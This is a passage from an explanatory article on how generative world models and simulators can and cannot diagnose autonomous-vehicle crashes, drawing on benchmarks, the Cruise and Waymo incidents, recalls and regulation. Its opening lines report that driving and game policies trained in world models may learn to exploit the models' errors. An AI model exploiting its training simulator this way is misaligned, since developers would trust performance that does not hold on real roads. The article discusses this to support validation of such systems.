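A lack of failures in the training data can't fully explain these results. DIAMOND's policy learned to play inside DIAMOND, and the humanoid's policy also trained through its world model, so both may have learned to exploit errors in their favour. LeWM's planner considers 300 plans at a time and prefers those with the best predicted results. If all 300 plans were equally bad and their forecasts differed only by chance, the best-looking plan would seem nearly three standard deviations better than it is. The game used to test DIAMOND was also harder than the one it had learned, because the test version repeated the previous action a quarter of the time.

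Driving policies can exploit their simulators in the same way, so an investigator should preferably diagnose a policy in a world model it was not trained in.

### Crashes that would not have happened

A world model can also produce failures that would not happen on the road. *Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi et al., 2025) studies models that predict the positions of vehicles on a map. Researchers usually rank such models by their realism score in the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition. The score combines nine measures, including speed, distance to other objects and collisions. In the standard test, the model moves every vehicle, including the ego vehicle. But when a developer trains or diagnoses a policy, the policy drives the ego vehicle and the model controls only the others.

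Schofield and colleagues therefore ran each scene twice, once in the standard way and once with the ego vehicle following its recorded path. In the first run of one scene, the model sent the ego vehicle through a junction without slowing down. In the second run, the ego vehicle stopped as the light turned yellow, as it had in the recording, and the vehicle behind failed to react and drove into it. Replayed traffic can cause the same kind of false collision, as with the taxi in the van example, but here the vehicle behind could have reacted.

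The researchers measured how far the realism score fell between the two runs:

ΔM = M − M̂

M is the score when the model moves everyone, and M̂ is the score when the ego vehicle follows its recording. The researchers called a simulation confused if M̂ was more than 0.05 below M. They calculated this difference both with and without the ego vehicle. Leaving the ego vehicle out misses collisions with it, while including it can hide a drop, because its recorded path is perfectly realistic and raises M̂.

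| Traffic model | Realism score | Confused scenes |
|---|---|---|
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 16.7% |
| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6% |
| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6% |

GUMP is more realistic than TrafficBots by the standard score, but its traffic was confused twice as often. SMART did best on both measures. Schofield and colleagues attribute this to SMART's training, in which it predicted the next movement from recorded traffic instead of from its own earlier predictions. TrafficBots and GUMP were trained in simulations where they controlled every vehicle, so they had little training with a vehicle that does something unexpected.

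The standard score also leaves out some of the vehicles that affect the ego vehicle's behaviour, and these are the vehicles an investigator cares about most. When the researchers added the missing vehicles, the share of confused scenes for TrafficBots rose from 16.7% to 24.8%.

They then retrained TrafficBots with a random tenth of the vehicles following their recorded paths. Its share of confused scenes fell to 7.2%, and its realism score dropped slightly, from 0.662 to 0.655. They didn't train a driving policy in any of these models, so the study doesn't show directly that less confused traffic produces better policies. Three models are also too few to establish how closely realism and confusion are related in general. But GUMP's results are enough to show that a higher realism score doesn't guarantee a better response to a changed action.

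### Failing for the wrong reason

Even a world model that produces the right number of failures may produce the wrong ones. WorldFailBench, which included the earlier example of the dropped cloth, tests this for robots that handle objects. Zhang and colleagues, a different team from the one that built the CARLA benchmark, ran the same policies from the same starting positions in a reference environment and in world models, and compared the failures. Their main results cover seven world models and use RoboTwin, a conventional simulator of two-armed robots. They tested five policies on 20 tasks, with 50 attempts at each combination.

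For each failure, two experts recorded the reason and the stage of the task where things first went decisively wrong. The reason was either poor planning, such as reaching for the wrong object, or poor execution, such as dropping the right one. The table shows how well each world model reproduced the differences between policies, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). The last column gives the average error in how often a policy fails for each reason. As a baseline, the researchers also ran the simulator a second time and compared the two runs.

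| | Agreement on success rates | Agreement on failure stages | Error in frequency of failure reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, second run | 0.94 | 0.90 | 6.1 points |
| DW05 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 15.9 points |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 18.4 points |
| Ctrl-World | 0.17 | 0.10 | 17.1 points |
| A2World | 0.04 | −0.06 | 21.1 points |
| BWM | 0.04 | 0.05 | 23.6 points |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | −0.08 | −0.05 | 33.5 points |
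| DreamDojo | −0.31 | −0.12 | 22.4 points |

With five policies and 20 tasks, chance would typically produce average correlations within about 0.11 of zero. DW05 therefore distinguishes better policies from worse ones far more reliably than chance. But DW05 and the other six are no better than chance at showing where each policy fails.

In one task, a policy had to arrange blocks by size. In the simulator, it failed while grasping the small block in 66% of attempts and while placing it in 16%. In DreamDojo, it failed while grasping the block in 6% of attempts and while placing it in 46%. Engineers who relied on DreamDojo would have worked on placing, even though the policy's main problem was grasping.

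The third test is the most relevant to counterfactual diagnosis because it measures whether a small change to a scene turns success into failure. Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs of scenes that differ only in the position, orientation or size of an object, but where a policy's success rate differs by at least 30 percentage points. They then fixed a set of 60 such pairs, measured the success rates again in the simulator, and ran the world models on both scenes in each pair.

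In one pair, turning a bottle another 20 degrees cut the policy's success rate in the simulator from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven world models predicted that the policy would do better, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points. Across all pairs, the models understated the size of the change in 400 of 420 comparisons. The researchers had selected the pairs for their large differences, so even a world model that responded at random would often understate them. But the models also struggled to predict which scene was harder. The best of them got this right in 69% of pairs for position, 59% for orientation and 76% for size.

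An investigator who used such a model to diagnose a crash could move the van back by two metres, see no effect and wrongly conclude that its position hadn't mattered. These results don't show how often this would happen in driving. Robots touch and grip objects, which is difficult to simulate, while a driving policy mostly has to avoid contact. OmniDreams is built on Cosmos-Predict-2.5, which had the largest error in failure reasons, but OmniDreams was trained further on driving.

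### What a correct ranking leaves open

The most favourable evidence for a driving world model comes from NVIDIA's own comparison of OmniDreams with NuRec. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* reports closed-loop tests of four policies in 501 scenes, each 20 seconds long. As in the red-light case, only the source of the images differed. The policies ranked in the same order with both sources when scored by total collisions and departures from the road. NVIDIA concludes that OmniDreams is a "faithful proxy" for testing policies.

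Putting the four policies in the right order was an easier test than it may appear, because three of them were the same policy, Alpamayo 1.5, run with four cameras, two cameras and one. It did worse with fewer cameras, as one would expect. If we assume that order, only the fourth policy's place was uncertain, and a random guess would have been right one time in four. The fourth policy, a smaller one that NVIDIA had built from OmniDreams itself, came first with both image sources.

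NVIDIA also uses NuRec here in place of real roads, and justifies this by counting incidents only while the car is within four metres of its recorded path, where reconstructions are most accurate. That makes NuRec a better reference, but it excludes the drives in which a policy strays furthest. Both sets of tests also used the same traffic, so they would share any mistakes in how other drivers behave. Comparing the two sets can't reveal those mistakes, but checking them against the same policies' results on real roads could.

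A correct ranking helps developers choose between policies but is much less useful for diagnosing individual failures. If one policy crashes in 10 drives and another in 20, a world model that misses half of each policy's crashes will show 5 and 10, and the ranking will still be correct. A world model could also get both totals right while putting every crash in the wrong place. If the real crashes all happen at side streets and the simulated ones all happen at roundabouts, developers will choose the better policy but then try to fix how it handles roundabouts instead of side streets.

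Such a mismatch is possible because AlpaSim tracks the vehicles separately from the images. A van that faded from OmniDreams's images would still be there for the car to hit. The policy would fail to brake for a van it couldn't see, and the collision would count against it as if the van had been visible. At traffic lights, an image error can instead go unpenalized, because AlpaSim's score ignores red lights. The drive in which OmniDreams turned a red light green would count as free of incidents unless the car then hit something or left the road.

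## What a simulated diagnosis can establish about a real crash

Crash investigators used counterfactuals long before generative models existed, and their work shows how much a successful rerun leaves unproven. In the van example, a simulator might reproduce the crash and then show the car stopping in time when it brakes after 1.0 second instead of 1.5. This establishes the effect of the delay only in the simulator. To draw the same conclusion about the real crash, the investigator has to know that the simulator is accurate about the factors that decide the outcome, which here are mainly the distance to the van and the strength of the brakes.

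Simple arithmetic is enough to answer this question. If the car brakes after 1.0 second, it stops short of the van as long as its deceleration is more than about 6 m/s². The logged impact speed of 29 km/h implies a deceleration of 7 m/s². If the car really hit the van at 33 km/h, the deceleration was just under 6 m/s², and braking half a second earlier would not have prevented the collision. The diagnosis therefore holds even if the logged speed is almost 4 km/h too low.

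Even a correct counterfactual can be useless as an explanation. If the car had left its depot ten seconds earlier, it would have passed the side street before the van came out. But leaving earlier is just as likely to put a car in the path of some other van. Anyone who replaces one driver with another in a simulated crash has to rule out such lucky timing as the reason the new driver avoids it.

### Replacing the drivers in fatal crashes

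Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, dealt with this problem when they tested how Waymo's driving system would have handled crashes between human road users. They began with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017, and excluded those with missing records, unsuitable vehicles, unmapped routes or speed limits above 72 km/h, which left 72. An outside engineering firm reconstructed these from police reports, photographs and any available data recorders, without knowing that Waymo would use the results.

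The researchers replaced one driver at a time, 91 in all. Of these, 52 were initiators, who had made the first unexpected move, such as running a red light. The other 39 were responders, who had to react to someone else's move.

Waymo's system keeps to the speed limit. If it took over from a speeding driver, it would reach the junction later and might miss the other vehicle by chance. The researchers therefore shifted its timing so that the two vehicles would collide if neither reacted. They started the simulated car far enough back that its sensors could not yet detect the other vehicle. The other vehicle followed its path without trying to avoid a collision.

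The system avoided the crash in all 52 simulations as the initiator. As the responder, it avoided 32 of 39 crashes and reduced the severity of four. In the other three, a vehicle hit it from behind, as in the original crash. In 20 of the 32 avoided crashes, it needed no hard braking or sharp steering.

The perfect score for initiators follows largely from the system's design. Replacing a car that ran a red light with one that stops at red lights removes the crash, which confirms a cause that was already clear. The responder results are more informative, but the replacement changes the driver's speed, attention, eyesight and reactions at once, so the results show that a different driver could have avoided the crash without showing which difference mattered.

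Scanlon and colleagues ran each simulation five times and kept the worst result. Each crash was avoided either in all five runs or in none. This shows that the software gives repeatable results, but five runs from the same wrong starting speed would also agree. The study used only one reconstruction of each crash, except that it tried several timings where it was unclear when a traffic light changed. It also assumed average sensor performance and left out most of the surrounding traffic, which police reports seldom describe. Some crashes were avoided only narrowly, so slightly different speeds or positions could have reversed the outcome.

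The timing adjustment also limits what the simulation can establish. Scanlon and colleagues point out that a driver's decision to turn across traffic may have depended on how fast the other car was approaching, but the simulation makes the driver turn anyway. It is therefore a fair test of how Waymo's system handles such a turn, but it does not show whether the driver would have turned in front of a slower car.

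A follow-up, *Collision avoidance effectiveness*, used the same reconstructed crashes to compare Waymo's system with NIEON, a model of an unimpaired human driver who keeps watching the conflict. Waymo's system drives up to the point of conflict and NIEON then takes over, so the comparison isolates the emergency response. NIEON also replaces the original study's awkward benchmark, which was drivers who had all been in fatal crashes.

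### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her, stopped for a fraction of a second, then pulled forward about six metres with her underneath. Cruise (2024) filed a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent with California's utilities regulator. The public version, which is heavily redacted, answers several "what if" questions with calculations of stopping distance and reaction time, and reports no simulation of the alternatives.

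| What changes | Exponent's conclusion |
|---|---|
| The robotaxi requests braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact | No contact |
| It requests braking later than that, but earlier than it did | Possibly a milder impact, by an amount Exponent did not determine |
| A human driver responds to the Nissan hitting the woman | Contact likely |
| A human driver responds to the woman landing in the lane | Contact likely |

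The robotaxi actually sent its braking command 0.25 seconds before contact and hit her at 30 km/h. At the 0.78-second deadline, she had only just landed in its lane, 6.5 metres ahead, so a car that waited for her to land would have had no time to recognise her before braking.

The Nissan struck the pedestrian in view of the robotaxi's cameras, 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. A policy that treated the first collision as a hazard would have had 2.1 seconds to request braking. Exponent concludes that the second collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the robotaxi had reacted to the first, which is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own deadline for requesting braking.

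Whether a human driver could have stopped in time depends on the standard of driving assumed, even when the physics is the same. Exponent assumed a reaction time of 2.0 to 3.0 seconds for an unexpected hazard at night, and almost all of that range exceeds the 2.1 seconds available. For an expected hazard, it gives 1.1 to 1.6 seconds, so a driver who had noticed the woman standing in the next lane and was ready for trouble could have stopped in time.

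*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) argues for a more demanding standard. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, notes that the robotaxi accelerated from about 9 to 22 km/h while the woman was crossing its lane, because it predicted she would be gone when it arrived. He considers this inconsistent with a California rule that drivers should slow down when approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk. He also objects that Exponent does not keep to one standard of comparison.

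The law firm that investigated Cruise's handling of the crash said the crash would not have happened but for the Nissan's driver. Koopman calls this narrowly true. A robotaxi must be able to respond to other people's mistakes, and the but-for test can identify the Nissan's driver as a cause without clearing the robotaxi.

The dragging is a separate failure with a clearer diagnosis. The robotaxi's software misclassified the impact as coming from the side, so the car tried to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but a map error caused the software to reject that position. Exponent calls the misclassification the root cause and the map error a contributing factor.

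On this account, correcting either error should have kept the car where it was, so a Shapley calculation would divide the blame equally between them. The classification error is still the better one to fix first, because it could cause the same failure on other streets, while correcting one mislabelled lane edge would help only at that location.

Exponent also ruled out a third possible cause without running a simulation. The software had repeatedly failed to classify the pedestrian ahead as a pedestrian. But after a collision, it treats every object other than a vehicle as it would a pedestrian, so more consistent classification would not have changed its decision to pull over.

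Cruise used simulation to estimate whether the failure could happen again. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covers 950 driving systems, describes a review of past driving data and "extensive simulation tests" of comparable circumstances. Cruise concluded that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The report doesn't give the number of simulations or compare them with real collisions, so an outsider cannot tell how much of that tenfold range comes from the simulator.

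In the report, Cruise also makes a counterfactual claim about the crash itself, that with the updated software the car "would have remained stationary". The report does not describe the test behind this claim, but an investigator could check it without a world model. The updated software would have acted differently only after the impact, and the log contains the sensor data up to that point. Running the updated software on those data would show whether it commands the car to stay stopped.

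The *ODI Resume* (2025) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, repeats Cruise's claim without describing an independent test. NHTSA closed its investigation after the recall and after Cruise had stopped operating, so the closure does not show that NHTSA accepted a simulated diagnosis as proof.

### Two recalls in 2026

Waymo's two recalls in the spring and summer of 2026 began with failures on real roads. On 20 April, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio drove at reduced speed into a flooded stretch of road (TTNews, 2026). Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says the defect is that, on faster roads, the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that may be impassable.

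The recall affected up to 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). Reuters' *Waymo to recall nearly 3,800 robotaxis over self-driving software issue* (2026) reports that Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps as a temporary remedy while it worked on a full one. Neither the description of the defect nor these accounts of the remedy cite a simulation.

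The wording suggests that the car can detect the water and still keep driving, but it does not show whether the software misjudges the depth or judges it correctly and chooses badly. The temporary remedy does not show this either, because keeping cars away from places that may flood would prevent the failure in both cases.

The June recall concerned closed construction zones on freeways. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) reports that up to 3,871 vehicles were affected, and Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that driving in these zones at speed increases the risk of a collision.

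The Chinese commentary *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (具身研习社, 2026) gives two reasons why a car might enter a closed road. It might fail to recognise the closure, or it might wrongly give priority to avoiding some other risk. The outcome is the same, but the commentary notes that the first looks like a perception fault and the second like a planning fault. A counterfactual in which the car receives a correct report of the closure could help distinguish them. If the car still enters, better perception alone will not fix the problem.

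The column also warns against treating the recall as evidence of a defect in world models, and the public record supports that caution. Waymo has shown its world model generating a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. That demonstration does not establish whether Waymo tested its cars on flooded high-speed roads, whether such a test would have predicted the failure, or whether the world model was used to train the software that failed.

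### Repairs in simulation and on the road

If a simulated diagnosis is right, a repair based on it should also work outside the simulator. *World Engine* (2026) offers a limited test of this. Its method searches driving logs for scenes where a policy fails, rebuilds them as neural reconstructions, and adds a traffic model that can vary other road users' behaviour. The method then trains the policy in these scenes by trial and error, with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour.

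The first test used 288 difficult nuPlan scenes that were not in the training data. The full method raised the share of four-second runs without a collision or road departure from 73.7% to 88.9%, and the car's score for progress along its route from 46.7 to 47.7. Training on fixed replays instead of interactive runs gave almost the same success rate, 87.2%, but lowered the progress score to 32.5, which crash counts alone would not have shown.

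These tests used the same kind of simulator as the training, so they could not expose a fault common to both. The researchers then applied the method to Huawei's driving system, starting from a policy trained on about 80,000 hours of driving. They tested the resulting policy on Huawei's simulation platform, which sends rendered sensor data to the computer used in the car.

| Simulated test | Cases | Change after training |
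|---|---|---|
| Collisions with vehicles cutting in | 643 | −45.5% |
| Collisions at intersections | 1,206, shared with the next row | −24.1% |
| Collisions with pedestrians and cyclists | 1,206, shared with the row above | −15.8% |
| Collisions with moving objects in ordinary driving | 10,986 | −13.2% |

In the far smaller road test, the retrained policy drove about 200 km in Shanghai, in two daytime runs and one at night, without anyone having to intervene. The original policy needed one intervention, when it tried to accelerate as another car moved into its lane. The other driver had to abandon the lane change.

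*World Engine* presents this as evidence that the safety gains carry over to the road, but a difference of one intervention is very weak evidence. If the retrained policy still needed an intervention every 200 km on average, it would have a 37% chance of completing the test without one. To rule out that rate at the usual 95% level, the policy would have to drive about 600 km without an intervention.

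In the test, the retrained policy handled a cut-in similar to the one in the original failure, but with a different driver and different timing. The researchers also did not stage the repaired simulated scenes on a track. The result is consistent with repairs working outside the simulator, but it cannot show that any particular repair did.

A more direct test would be to choose a set of failures before training, stage safe versions of them on a track, and run the original and retrained policies many times in each. For example, a soft dummy vehicle could cut in at a fixed distance and speed. If the retrained policy failed as often as the original, it would have learned to handle something in the simulator other than the real manoeuvre.

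*World Engine* reports that its traffic model is less faithful for pedestrians and cyclists. Its search can find only the types of failure that already appear in the logs. Repeated rounds of training made the smaller nuPlan policy unstable, so a repair that works in the first round may stop working in later ones.

### What regulators ask of simulated evidence

Regulators who accept simulated tests want evidence about the simulator as well as the car. EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires manufacturers that rely on virtual testing to demonstrate the credibility of the whole chain of tools. It breaks credibility down into five properties:

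- capability: what the tools can do, and the risks of using them;
- accuracy: how well they reproduce the data they are meant to match;
- correctness: whether their data and algorithms are sound;
- usability: what training and experience their users need;
- fitness for purpose: whether they suit the driving conditions and the assessment in question.

The manufacturer also has to document where its data came from, track versions, and examine how sensitive the results are to their inputs. It has to validate the tools against real measurements and characterise the remaining uncertainty. UN guidelines for validating automated driving use the same five properties.

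The UN regulation for driverless systems adopted in June 2026 likewise requires manufacturers to show that their virtual tools are credible. It was not yet in force at the start of December, because countries have six months to object to a new UN regulation. Both sets of rules cover vehicle approval and do not set a standard of proof for explaining an individual crash, but they are a useful test of what a generative counterfactual can support.

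With four cameras, the simulated car in OmniDreams can change its path only every 533 milliseconds, which is too coarse to test braking half a second earlier in the van example.

Accuracy is harder to demonstrate. An investigator can check whether the model reproduces the recorded crash when the car takes its recorded actions. The investigator can also stage a soft dummy van on a test track and compare real and simulated braking at several delays. Passing both checks would support the model's account of braking in general. But the drive in which this car braked earlier never happened and can't be measured, so claims about it depend on the model's structure and on what the investigator inferred about the van, the driver and the road.

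A world model needs to be validated for the question it is used to answer. NVIDIA's comparison of OmniDreams with NuRec tested the ranking of driving policies, so it does not validate OmniDreams for finding the cause of a crash. Similarly, approval for dry city streets would not make a model suitable for studying a crash on spilled diesel. Each new version also needs to be checked again, because retraining a neural network to improve one kind of scene can change its behaviour in others.

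Simulated outcomes can easily understate the uncertainty about a real crash. An investigator might generate 100 rollouts with earlier braking and find that the car stops in time in 90. That 90% is the success rate under the simulation's assumptions, not necessarily the chance that earlier braking would have prevented the real crash. If every rollout assumes a dry road, the results don't account for uncertainty about grip. The investigator would have to vary the grip within the range that fits the log, and state which assumptions about hidden causes cannot be resolved from the data.

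A generative counterfactual could therefore help support a narrow claim, such as that a policy brakes earlier when a van is easier to see. The investigator would also need real tests of the car's brakes and of how the policy responds to similar images. The rollout alone is far from enough to show that a better view of the van would have prevented this particular crash.

### When the dangerous test cannot take place

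The best argument for using simulation anyway is that the alternatives are often worse. No one can repeatedly drive a car at a pedestrian to see when it brakes, and waiting for enough real crashes is not practical either. Scanlon and colleagues cite estimates that it would take more than 10 billion miles of driving in the United States to establish with statistical confidence how well a system prevents fatal collisions. Waymo reports nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles, about 2% of that distance.

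Simulation also lets investigators compare explanations before anyone changes the software. They can place the same flood on a slow street and a fast road, or keep the road the same and vary only the water's depth. If an explanation predicts that the car will stop in one version but not the other, engineers can then look for a safe physical test of that difference. This is useful even if some rollouts are wrong, because engineers don't base the decision on the rollouts alone.

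The simulator may share the policy's blind spots. Suppose developers train a policy and a world model on the same recordings, in which water on the road is nearly always shallow. The policy may treat a deep flood as a large puddle, and the world model may then show the car driving through without losing control. Optimistic bias would make this result more likely. The simulation would appear to confirm that the policy made a safe choice, although the policy and the world model had learned the same mistake.

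A second world model trained on the same recordings would add little protection against the first one's errors. A physical model of water and tyres, or measurements from a controlled flood, would be more useful because either could be wrong in a different way. Exponent's braking calculation has a similar advantage because another engineer can check the speed, distance and delay without trusting Cruise's driving software.

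Independent checks cannot fully settle what would have happened when the outcome depends on another person's response. A track test can show that the car would have stopped before reaching the van if it had braked earlier, but not how the taxi driver behind the car would have reacted. If the taxi might have hit the car and pushed it into the van, the investigator can report that earlier braking would have avoided the original impact while leaving open whether it would have prevented every collision.
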